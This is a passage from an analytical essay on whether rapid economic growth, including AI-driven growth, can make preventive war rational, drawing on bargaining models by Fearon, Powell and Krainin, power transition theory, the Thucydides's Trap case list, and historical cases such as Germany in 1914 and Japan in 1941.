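The budgets in A. J. P. Taylor's *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) help explain the result. Between 1900 and 1914, Germany's yearly naval spending rose from about £7 million to £22 million and Britain's from £29 million to £47 million. Britain added roughly £1.20 for each extra pound that Germany spent, the kind of reaction Richardson's first term describes. Britain would have spent some of that money on its fleet anyway, since it also had France and Russia to consider for part of the period.

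But the race did not escalate without limit, even though talks to restrain it failed, including a visit to Berlin by the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, in 1912. The main reason, which Richardson's two-state model leaves out, is that Germany also had to defend land borders with France and Russia. Its army budget rose from about £41 million in 1910 to £88 million in 1914, while Britain, an island with a small army, could concentrate on ships. How each country divided its budget therefore mattered far more than Germany's small growth advantage. The Churchill Archives Centre judges that Britain was "on top of things by 1913", though the cost caused immense public controversy.

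### The Soviet defense burden

The Soviet Union kept up with the United States militarily for a long time by spending a larger share of its smaller output on defense. In 1973 its output was 43% of America's. The United States spent about 5.5% of its output on defense in the mid-1970s, so the Soviet Union had to spend about 13% to match it. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the actual Soviet share, to between 11% and 13%.

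Over time this effort built up a very large Soviet military stock. According to the CIA figures Hildebrandt uses, Soviet military spending grew 4% to 5% a year from 1967 to 1977. Hildebrandt calculates that the Soviet stock grew from $434 billion in 1972 to $557 billion in 1977, at 1979 prices, while the American stock stayed near $509 billion. The Soviet Union had thus overtaken the United States in accumulated arms with an economy less than half the size. The calculation is only illustrative, because no direct count of the Soviet stock existed and Hildebrandt had to assume that Soviet weapons lasted as long as American ones.

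Military parity became harder to maintain as Soviet growth slowed. By 1990 Soviet output was back to 34% of American output. If the United States spent 6% of its output on defense, roughly its share in the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union would have had to spend almost 18% of its own to match it. The CIA estimated that the Soviet share was 15% to 17% in the 1980s. This spending also took resources from investment that might have restored growth. How far this contributed to the Soviet collapse is still disputed. For the argument about growth, it matters more that the Soviet Union kept up militarily for decades. The political scientist Robert Powell thinks the expense of doing so can tempt a state to fight instead of paying it forever.

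### How armed forces adopt new technology

A larger budget buys newer equipment, but armed forces differ widely in how they use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It had the world's best battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot targets for those battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this history to argue that the effect of a technology depends more on how organizations adopt it than on who invents it.

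In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and on how hard it is for armed forces to reorganize around it. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Reorganizing is hard when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. Rich states can easily afford the financial cost, but leading armed forces often find reorganizing hardest, because it is difficult to argue for upheaval in a force that is already ahead.

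Daniels and Chang give examples of resistance to military change. The US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. Many European monarchies declined to copy Napoleon's mass armies even after he had repeatedly beaten them, because arming the population threatened the social hierarchy within their own forces. Medium-sized powers can sometimes adapt faster than large ones, which would weaken the link between economic size and military strength just when technology is changing most.

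Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) makes a similar argument about whole economies. Electricity, machine tools and other general-purpose technologies raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades. Ding attributes America's rise in the late nineteenth century to its broad supply of engineers who could put new machinery to use. Germany led at the time in some of the newest industries, such as chemicals. If Ding is right, a state that leads in AI research could still be slow to gain economic or military strength from it.

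Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and wrote in 2018 that no armed force had yet used it in a way that amounted to a military innovation. His article covers only narrow systems built for single tasks. Much of its discussion of the technology has aged, but the organizational problems have aged less. Daniels and Chang point out that an armed force needs well-labeled data from many kinds of sensors, people who can test systems that are hard to interpret, and protection against enemies who tamper with the data. Money helps with all of these, but buying a model doesn't provide any of them.

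In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2026) examine which kinds of force AI would favor. They consider quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They advise the US military to look for uses of AI that rely on mass, deception, delegated command and resilience to hacking, and suggest that this might mean changing important parts of how it traditionally operates.

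A shift toward mass would also shorten the lag between output and military strength, because cheap drones wear out or become obsolete much faster than ships. If both states in the worked example lost half of their military stock each year instead of 7%, the rising state's military lead after ten years would be 1.84 to 1, close to its lead in output, rather than 1.31 to 1.

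## When does an expected shift in power make attack rational?

A state that is losing its military lead can attack while it still has one. The lead alone doesn't make an attack sensible, because war kills people and destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that result in advance and avoid the deaths and destruction. A theory of preventive war has to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

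### Why war is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split between $31 and $69. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what is in dispute. Both then prefer peace if A receives a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

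The result holds only if leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's survival and the two sides can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, since states can trade land, pay each other or link one issue to another. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that two states could avoid war even over an indivisible prize by drawing lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. They would still have to get the loser to accept the outcome.

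Many familiar explanations of war are therefore incomplete. A state may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but that doesn't explain why it passed up a settlement worth even more. A rival's growth is also an incomplete explanation, because a rising state that is weaker today and doesn't want a war could offer concessions now and promise more later.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such bargains fail. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have an incentive to bluff. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each will demand at least $80, and no split can satisfy both. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the agreement later. Growth rates are mostly public, so they are more likely to cause a war through a commitment problem.

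### A promise the rising state can't make

Suppose the $100 arrives every year for ten years. The two states can fight once, at a cost of $20 each, and the winner takes everything from then on. Today each has an even chance of winning, but after the first year the rising state's chance will jump to 90%.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect $480 (half of $1,000, minus $20). An even split every year would give each side $500, so both would prefer that to war. But once the rising state is stronger, it has no reason to keep splitting the money evenly. The declining state could then expect only $70 from a war (a tenth of the remaining $900, minus $20), so the rising state can offer it little more than $70 for the last nine years combined. Even if the declining state gets the entire $100 in the first year, it ends up with about $170, which is less than the $480 it can expect from fighting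 at once.

Both states in this example judge the odds and each other's motives correctly. The rising state may sincerely want to share equally, and both would gain if it could commit itself to doing so. But no court or police force can make states keep such an agreement. Fearon points out that the declining state can't commit itself either. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state would have nothing to gain from its new strength, and the declining state would not need to attack now.

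Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whereas a common explanation is that it fears a future attack. A declining state may therefore attack a rival that has no plans for conquest. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to extract concessions.

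### How large must the shift be?

Powell generalizes this argument with a model in which two states divide a flow of benefits each period and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight to lock in a share of the flow, but fighting destroys part of it, and the share each state could win changes over time. To avoid an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. It can concede all of the current period's benefits, but for later periods it can credibly promise only what remains after it takes what it could then win by force.

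Peace breaks down if the rising state's war prospects improve, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could win by fighting today. If war destroys a fraction d of the total, the two sides' war prospects add up to 1 − d, and the surplus is d. (The letter d stood for wear on weapons in the stock equation.) When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the rising state's chance of winning must increase by more than

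d / (1 − d)

in a single period. If war destroys 5% of what is in dispute, this is about 5 percentage points. It is 11 points if war destroys 10%, and 25 points if it destroys 20%. A costlier war therefore requires a larger shift.

The same logic covers preemptive attacks. If striking first improves a state's odds of winning, continuing to negotiate suddenly shifts power to its rival by giving the rival the chance to strike first. With d at 10%, peace fails when a state's chance of winning is more than 11 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it waits and is attacked. Ceding a small piece of territory can also shift power suddenly if it includes something like a mountain pass, because losing the pass may greatly weaken the state.

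Economic growth rarely produces a shift this large in one year. China's rise against the United States was the fastest in the table of rivalries, yet China's share of the two countries' combined output rose by only one to two percentage points a year between 1990 and 2007. If each percentage point of output share adds one point to the chance of winning, a two-point shift could cause a war only if fighting destroyed less than about 2% of what was in dispute. On this evidence, growth shifts power too slowly to cause a preventive war.

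### Slow shifts that continue for years

Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. A declining state doesn't compare this year only with next year. It can look ahead to a time when many small shifts have added up, and it may do better to fight now than to arrive there peacefully. Krainin's condition for war is

(1 − p_t)(1 − d) + max over k of [δ^k × p_(t+k) × (1 − d)] > 1

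The total value of what is in dispute, now and in all future years, is 1. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p_t if it begins in year t, and p_(t+k) if it begins k years later. As before, d is the fraction of the value that war destroys. The discount factor, δ, is how much a benefit that arrives next year is worth today, as a fraction of the same benefit now. If δ is 0.97, a benefit ten years away is worth 74% of an immediate one. "Max over k" means that k is the number of years that makes the expression in brackets largest.

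The condition follows from comparing war with the best possible peace:

1. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p_t and keeps what the war hasn't destroyed. Its prospects are worth (1 − p_t)(1 − d), the first term.
2. The rising state always has the option of waiting k years and then fighting. In today's terms that is worth δ^k × p_(t+k) × (1 − d), so it won't accept a peace worth less.
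3. The declining state can therefore get at most 1 minus that amount from peace. If war now is worth more, peace can't last.

With k fixed at 1, this is Powell's condition for a shift over one period. Allowing k to be larger can only make war easier to justify. If the condition holds in no year, some schedule of concessions would keep both sides from fighting.

### A worked example

Suppose two states are of equal size, so p_t is 0.5. A war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute, δ is 0.97, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output. The declining state grows at 2% a year. The table gives the left side of the condition, which must exceed 1 for war to follow.

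| Growth of the rising state | Looking one year ahead | Looking ahead to the worst year | Which year that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 1.006 | 9 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 1.07 | 8 |

If the rising state grows 10% a year, the condition for a rational attack never holds. Its chance of winning climbs to 68% after ten years, but so slowly that discounting cancels most of the effect. The threshold is about 19% growth, so the condition barely holds at 20% and clearly holds at 30%. If the declining state looked only one year ahead, it would have no reason to attack at any of these rates. The rising state would have to grow by about 74% in a year to give it one.

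In the 20% case, the declining state does better by fighting now, even over something nine years away, than by accepting concessions this year and fighting next year. War today is worth 0.45 to it. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 46%, and a war then is worth only 0.40 in today's terms. The most the rising state can concede in the meantime is everything in dispute during that year, which is worth 0.03. Waiting therefore leaves the declining state with at most 0.43.

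Even a temporary growth advantage can make attack rational. In this example, 30% growth for three years is enough, as is 20% for seven, provided that the rising state keeps its lead afterward. Fast growth tends to fade quickly, so a three-year boom is much more plausible than a thirty-year one. But in the rivalries since 1700, no great power has grown at either rate for even three years. *Situational Awareness* predicts that AI will produce growth in this range.

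### How much depends on the assumptions

The 19% threshold depends on the assumptions behind it. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the growth rate the rising state then needs for the condition to hold. The declining state still grows at 2%.

| Assumption | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 19% |
| War destroys 5% instead of 10% | 14% |
| War destroys 20% | 47% |
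| War destroys a third or more | No rate is high enough |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 7% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 33% |
| Rising state starts at half its rival's size | 13% |
| Rising state starts at twice its rival's size | 40% |
| Odds of winning depend on the square of the output ratio | 10% |
| Odds of winning depend on the ratio of military stocks | 37% |
| Rising state can concede at most half of what is in dispute | 5% |

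If war destroys a third or more of what is in dispute, no growth rate can justify an attack by a declining state that starts from an even chance, because decline can take away at most its 50% chance of victory. The 10% loss in the worked example is permanent, so it comes out of every future year as well as the present one. Temporary damage would count for much less than the share lost during the years of fighting.

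Patience makes preventive war more likely. If the discount factor δ is 0.99, growth of 7.4% is enough to make attack rational, but it has to continue for almost thirty years before the threat peaks. The government must also believe it can predict growth that far ahead. Growth forecasts have been poor even over ten years, and a declining state has less to fear if it expects its rival's growth to fall back toward the average.

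In this model, a declining state has more reason to attack a small challenger than one that has already caught up. If the rising state starts at half its rival's size, the declining state has a two-in-three chance of winning today, so by waiting it gives up a better chance of victory than it would have against an equal. According to power transition theory, however, the danger of war is greatest when the challenger is close to parity.

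In the rows about winning, the condition depends on how output becomes military power. If superior numbers bring more than proportional gains, as in Lanchester's square law, growth just above 10% is enough. If the odds instead follow the stock of weapons, which lags behind output, the rising state needs growth of 37%, assuming the same defense share and rate of wear as in the earlier example. Technology that shortened the lag would bring the threshold closer to 19%.

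The last row of the table may be the most important. The condition assumes that the rising state can concede everything in dispute, year after year, until it has grown stronger, which few governments could survive. If it can never concede more than half, growth of just under 5% is enough to make attack rational, though the growth advantage must then last about 35 years. At 10% growth, seven years is enough. So whether a boom like China's makes attack rational depends less on the rate and duration of growth than on how much the rising state can concede while it is still weak.

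To test the condition on China's actual rise, suppose American leaders in 1990 had known how the two economies would grow, and had measured each side's chance of victory by its share of combined output at purchasing-power parity. With the other assumptions of the worked example, the left side of the condition comes to 0.97, just short of the level above which attack is rational. It would exceed 1 if war destroyed less than about 7.6% of what was in dispute, but two nuclear-armed states could hardly expect a war to destroy so little. China's share of output also overstated its military strength in 1990.

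These models also all treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell drops that assumption in a separate model, in which a ruling faction decides on war and cares about staying in power. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80% of the state's gains and the opposition gets 20%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. If the war is an even contest that destroys 10% of what is in dispute, the faction will settle only if it gets at least two-thirds of it. The other state will give up at most 55%, so the two states go to war even though the balance of power between them has not shifted.

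### When the rising state chooses to arm

Powell and Krainin take the shift in power as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that many shifts result from a decision, such as the decision to build nuclear weapons, so the threat of war can prevent them. Suppose a declining state can see its rival start to arm, and would rather attack than let it finish a large buildup. The rival knows this, so it doesn't start.

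Hidden arming removes this restraint. Suppose a state spends 5 units on a weapons program, gains 30 if it succeeds, and loses 40 in an attack if the program is discovered. The program is worth trying only if the chance of discovery is below about 36%. When detection is that unlikely, a lack of evidence can't reassure the declining state. It may attack on suspicion, sometimes against a state that has no program. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

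Their argument applies less directly to economic growth. A government can hardly hide a doubling of its economy, but a threat that deters a weapons program may fail to deter growth, because a state doesn't grow mainly to threaten its neighbors and would give up a great deal by stopping. A rising state can still hide how it uses the growth, for instance how much of a civilian industry could switch to making weapons. Better information about this would reduce the risk of an attack on suspicion, but it would not remove the commitment problem, which arises in Krainin's example even though both sides can see everything.

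In the standard models, a rising state shouldn't start a war, because it will be stronger if it waits. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Germany and Japan were weak but rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. A theory that takes growth as given can't explain why such a state would expect its position to get worse. A state that depends on others for markets or raw materials may be growing quickly and still have reason to doubt that its growth will last. Current growth alone therefore doesn't show which side expects to be worse off if it waits.

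### Can states bargain over future power?

If an expected shift in power would make peace impossible, the rising state could give up some of the power it expects to gain. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models this option over two periods, with states dividing both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. In this model, war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up military resources now, so its rival doesn't have to trust a promise about how it will use them later.

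States have often bargained in this way. Chadefaux describes how the French minister Choiseul, rebuilding France's navy in the eighteenth century, limited it to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, mainly to slow the growth of the American navy. The reductions included 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the powers restored the balance by giving Austria part of Poland. This kept the peace between Austria and Russia at the expense of Poland, which had no part in their rivalry.

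Such examples may understate how common this kind of restraint is. A state that expects a buildup to provoke its rivals may never begin one, and there will then be no treaty or crisis as evidence of the decision. This also makes the argument hard to test, since a state that decided not to arm for this reason looks much the same as one that never wanted to.

A rising state can give up battleships much more easily than economic growth. A warship is useful mainly for fighting, so a state that scraps one loses little else. Growth makes people richer as well as the state stronger, and Chadefaux suggests that China, for example, might not be willing to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbors. The rising state could instead limit how it uses its wealth, by capping its navy or pulling troops back from a border. But as long as its economy keeps growing, it can rebuild those forces later, and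 faster than before, so such limits delay the military threat without stopping the economic shift behind it.

One way to avoid war is to transfer the sources of power gradually. In an unpublished 1996 paper, Fearon studied two states bargaining over territory that affects who would win a war. He found that if small transfers cause only small changes in power, the two sides never fight, even though each concession by the weaker side leads to further demands. Chadefaux finds that this result depends on both states valuing the future equally. If the rising state cares mostly about the present, it won't make large sacrifices today in return for later benefits. A declining state that cares more about the future will then expect to lose power without compensation, and may fight.

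Chadefaux speculates that autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones because they expect to stay in office longer. If so, the most dangerous combination would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. He admits that nobody can observe discount rates directly, so this is a guess. In the rivalry between the United States and China, the autocracy is the rising state.

Other countries can also make a bargain harder to reach. If a rising state weakens itself to reassure one rival, it becomes weaker against all the others. China, for instance, would have to consider India and Russia before accepting limits designed to reassure the United States. Chadefaux shows in a model with three states that this problem can make war the better choice even when concessions are possible, and it grows with the number of rivals. His model leaves out alliances, which might ease the problem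 or make it worse.

Domestic politics creates further obstacles. Weapons and territory can carry religious or national meaning beyond their military use, so leaders who give them up take a personal risk. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt in 1930 after signing the London naval agreement, which followed up the Washington treaty. Even a leader willing to accept limits can't guarantee that a successor will keep them. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, also can't be divided, so a concession may be too small to reassure the rival or large enough to leave the conceding state exposed.

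### When peace itself costs too much

Most of these models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of keeping the peace. Powell points out that they therefore omit a reason for war that doesn't require any shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival only by spending heavily on arms every year. If it could remove the rival in a single war, it could spend that money on other things from then on.

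President Eisenhower seems to have considered preventive war in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about how long the country could afford it.

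In Powell's model, each state divides its resources between arms and consumption, and the winner of a war takes over the loser's resources and no longer needs to arm. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m1 + m2 + (1 − d) × a

As before, d is the fraction of resources that war destroys. The terms m1 and m2 are each state's arms spending as a share of the two states' combined resources. The last term accounts for the advantage of surprise, where a is the difference between the first state's chance of winning when it arms specially for an attack and its chance when the rival does so. Without this advantage, the comparison is between what war destroys and what both sides spend on arms.

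If two states each spend 3% of their output on defense, a war between them would have to destroy very little to be worth fighting. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together spent more, between 8% and 9% of their combined output. A war that permanently destroyed a smaller share than this might have seemed worthwhile to one of them, but a nuclear war would have destroyed far more.

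A rival's faster growth can strengthen this motive even when it shifts power too slowly to satisfy Krainin's condition. To keep matching the rival's military spending, a state must devote a larger share of its output to defense each year for as long as the rival grows faster.

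## Have declining states attacked rivals that were outgrowing them?

In the bargaining models, a declining state attacks only if the coming shift in power is large compared with the cost of war. Real governments don't calculate discount factors, so the models can't settle whether slower growth has ever driven a state to war. Political scientists have looked for evidence by counting wars between great powers, and historians by reading what leaders said while deciding whether to fight. We can learn little from the counts about who attacked or why. In the documents, leaders worry much more about a rival's weapons and railways than about its growth rate.

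### Power transition theory

Much of the counting comes from power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958. In his account, the strongest state sets up an international order that benefits itself and its friends. War becomes likely when a state that dislikes this order grows until it nearly matches the dominant one. While the gap is wide, the challenger can't win and the dominant state has no need to fight. According to the older balance-of-power doctrine, by contrast, equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory.

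Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), using total output to measure power. They compared pairs of leading states over periods of about twenty years. War followed in five of the ten pairs where one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the ten where neither was. Overtaking therefore looked necessary for a major war but not sufficient.

Five out of ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study covered only four wars, so at least two of the five pairs fought in the same one. In a roundtable by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) on Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*, Jack Levy doubts that two of the four, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, belong in the test, since none of the states involved was challenging Britain or the global order. Later studies do support a link between equal power and war. In *Balances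 of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, Moul (2009) tested three rival theories on the European powers and concluded that parity encourages war.

The theory also requires the challenger to be dissatisfied. American output passed Britain's in the 1870s without a war. Power transition theorists say this is because the United States was content with the British-led order. They may be right, but Levy points out that they have never agreed on how to measure satisfaction. Without an independent measure, it is easy to call a state satisfied because it didn't fight.

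Even if parity makes war more likely, it is little help in predicting whether war will break out within a given ten years. Researchers in this tradition treat two states as equals once the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's power. By Maddison's estimates, Germany's output reached 80% of Britain's in the early 1890s, about two decades before they fought. China's output reached 80% of that of the United States around 2012 at purchasing-power parity, but still hasn't at market exchange rates.

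In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler also found that defeated great powers usually returned to their prewar growth path within fifteen to twenty years, a pattern they called the phoenix factor. Germany lost in 1918 and was the strongest military power in Europe again by 1940. The bargaining models assume that victory permanently settles the dispute. If the loser recovers within a generation, a war to stop its growth is worth much less than those models imply, unless the victor is prepared to occupy or break up the country.

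### Does the rising or the declining state start the war?

Organski thought that the challenger attacks before it catches up, although he admitted that this would be foolish. Organski and Kugler later concluded that it attacks after overtaking its rival. A 2000 book by their successors reported that the danger is greatest before the challenger overtakes and falls afterward, so even the theory's proponents have not settled when the challenger attacks.

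In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland rejects all of these answers and argues that the likely attacker is the state with the strongest armed forces, once it expects to decline. He finds this pattern in both world wars and in seven major wars before 1900. He agrees with the standard bargaining models that a rising state should wait, and adds that it should do so even if it wants status rather than security.

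In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers determines how strong the attacker must be. If there are several, a declining state needs a clear military lead, since it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it may attack when the two are roughly equal, or even when it is the weaker one. War also becomes more likely when leaders expect the decline to be deep and impossible to reverse. Copeland separates military power from economic and potential power because a state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival can't expect to keep its lead by spending more.

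Both sides can use the First World War as evidence because they compare Germany with different rivals. Organski and Kugler compare it with Britain, against which it was rising. Copeland compares it with Russia and sees Germany as about to decline. He also cites estimates that Germany in 1914 was almost as strong militarily as Britain, France and Russia combined, although its economy was only slightly larger than Britain's.

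Levy agrees with Copeland about 1914 but doesn't think one pattern covers every case. He treats attacks by rising states and preventive attacks by declining ones as separate routes to war. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gave examples of both in 2019: Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941, and Germany attacked Russia in both world wars while Germany was stronger but expected to decline. Patrick Rhamey, another member of the roundtable, defends power transition theory. He cites a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke, which found that dominant states were less likely to attack first than challengers that had already overtaken them.

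Copeland has the better argument about incentives, but his evidence is harder to judge. Almost any great power is losing ground to some other state in some respect, so a historian who knows that a war followed can usually find a decline that seems to explain it. The test is whether leaders at the time gave that decline as their reason for going to war.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. This is the most widely quoted count, and it comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who popularized the phrase "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger that arises in such rivalries.

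The total of twelve combines wars that the ruling power began with wars that the rising power began. In the 1520s Francis I of France, the ruling power in Allison's terms, pushed his allies to invade the lands of the rising Habsburgs. A few years later the Ottomans, who were rising, invaded Hungary and besieged Vienna. Sweden was also rising when it landed an army in Germany in 1630, but its king, Gustavus Adolphus, had warned his nobles that the Catholic powers were coming closer "as one wave follows another", which sounds like the reasoning of a state in decline.

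Economic growth also played a small part in several of the early cases. The Habsburgs became a threat to France when Charles of Spain won election as Holy Roman emperor, and Spain became a threat to Portugal when Columbus reached the Americas. England enlarged its fleet from 39 major ships to 80 between 1649 and 1651, just before its first war with the Dutch. A government that already has the money and shipyards can double its navy in two years, but no great power's economy has ever doubled that quickly.

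Critics have focused on how Allison's team chose its cases. In the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team replies that selection bias doesn't arise because it tried to include every case rather than a sample, and that it relied on leading historians' judgment rather than its own. But MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, found that the count had changed from 11 wars in 15 cases to 12 in 16, and that the team had later replaced one peaceful case with another. The project also listed 14 possible additions, seven of which led to war. Adding all of them would lower the share of wars from 75% to 63%. Historians probably also write more about rivalries that ended in war, so a search through leading histories is likely to miss some that ended peacefully.

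The share is harder to interpret without knowing how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. The wars between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans on the list run from 1526 to 1699, and the European powers were at war somewhere in most of those years. Two neighbors with a long rivalry would probably have fought at some point regardless of their growth rates.

The team's classification of the cases can also be disputed. The team concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so it relied on historians' descriptions to judge who was rising. Levy objects that Allison presents the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, although their naval race was largely over by 1912 and Germany's main fear was Russia. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same sixteen cases by whether the rivals had alliances. Nine of the ten with alliances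 led to war, compared with three of the six without. Predicting war whenever the rivals had alliances and peace whenever they did not would therefore be right in twelve cases, the same number that Allison cites as ending in war.

Allison claims less than many people who quote him. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison accepts that sixteen cases are too few to establish any law. The Belfer Center says that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria. Shifts between leading powers may help cause some of the worst wars, but most wars have other causes.

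### Slow decline or a deadline?

Leaders may fear a rival's gradual economic growth, which rarely moves a state's share of combined output by more than a percentage point or two in a year. Or they may fear the date on which the rival will finish something specific, such as a fleet or a bomb. In the bargaining models, a sudden change like this gives a much stronger reason to attack than gradual growth does.

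RAND's *Striking First* (2006) reduces the decision to attack first to two variables: how certain leaders are that the enemy will eventually attack, and how much advantage they gain by fighting now rather than later. Attacking becomes more attractive as either increases. A deadline mostly affects the second, because it shows leaders when their own chance will end but not whether the rival will ever attack.

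| Decision | Trend in relative output | Deadline that leaders discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914: war | Russia gaining very slowly | Russian army and railways, by about 1917 |
| Japan, 1941: war | Japan gaining on the United States | Oil reserves, within two years; the new US fleet, by 1944 |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54: no attack | Soviet Union gaining slowly after 1950 | A large Soviet nuclear arsenal, by 1954 |
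| United States and China, 1963–64: no attack | China very far behind | First Chinese nuclear test |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981: air raid | Iraqi boom in the 1970s, then war with Iran | Fuel in the reactor, within months |
| United States and Iraq, 2003: invasion | Iraq very far behind | A possible bomb, in one to six years |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 and 2026: air strikes | Iran not catching up | A possible bomb, within months by Israel's account |

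### Germany in 1914

After losing to Japan in 1905 and backing down over Bosnia in 1909, Russia spent heavily on its armed forces. According to Roads to the Great War (2025), a history blog, its Great Program was to produce an army of 1.7 million men by 1917, with more firepower and larger reserves. France was lending it money for railways toward the German border so that the army could assemble faster. By some estimates, the Russian army would have been ready 18 days after the order to mobilize, only about three days behind Germany's.

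Those railways threatened Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east before Russia was fully ready. Levy stresses that German leaders feared Russia's improvements would make a war on two fronts impossible to win, and that they didn't fear a war with Russia alone.

In February 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, wrote that Russia's readiness for war had "made gigantic strides" since 1905. That spring he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. We know of this conversation only from Jagow's later recollection. But during the July crisis Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London that in a few years Russia would have its strategic railways and Baltic fleet and would crush Germany by weight of numbers.

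Historians still dispute whether this fear caused the war. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders wanted a war to make Germany a world power and used the July crisis to get one. Lambi, in *Epilogue Conclusions*, writes that the army had advocated preventive war since 1912 and saw its opportunity in 1914. The army's reasons included its enemies' current weaknesses as well as their future strength, since it thought Russian troops lacked confidence and French troops were badly trained. Marc Trachtenberg, in a paper summarized by H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. He therefore argues that the preventive motive alone isn't enough to make Germany the main culprit.

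The timing is a problem for any purely preventive explanation. Russia was weakest in 1905, with its army beaten and a revolution at home, but Germany didn't attack. In 1912 and 1913 the generals asked for war, but the government held back. Their argument became policy only after the Austrian heir was assassinated and Germany decided to support Austria against Serbia. The Russian deadline probably made German leaders more willing to risk a general war in the summer of 1914, without being enough to start one.

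Economic growth contributed only indirectly. Russian and German output had grown at almost the same rate since 1900. The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI* summarizes the historian Adam Tooze's argument that uneven development shifted the military balance through manpower, tax revenue and railways. That is plausible, since Russia needed a growing economy to pay for its program. But Russia's economy had been growing for decades, and Berlin was alarmed by what Russia had begun to buy with that growth.

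### Japan in 1941

Japan was the rising state in economic output. According to the figures Monteiro and Debs use, its economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940, partly because the Depression hit the United States so hard. A theory based on growth alone would predict that Japan would wait and that the United States might attack.

The naval balance was about to shift against Japan. In July 1940, after France fell, Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which enlarged the planned American fleet by about 70%. Japanese naval planners had long believed they needed at least 70% of American strength to defend the western Pacific. They expected to have about that much at the end of 1941, then 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

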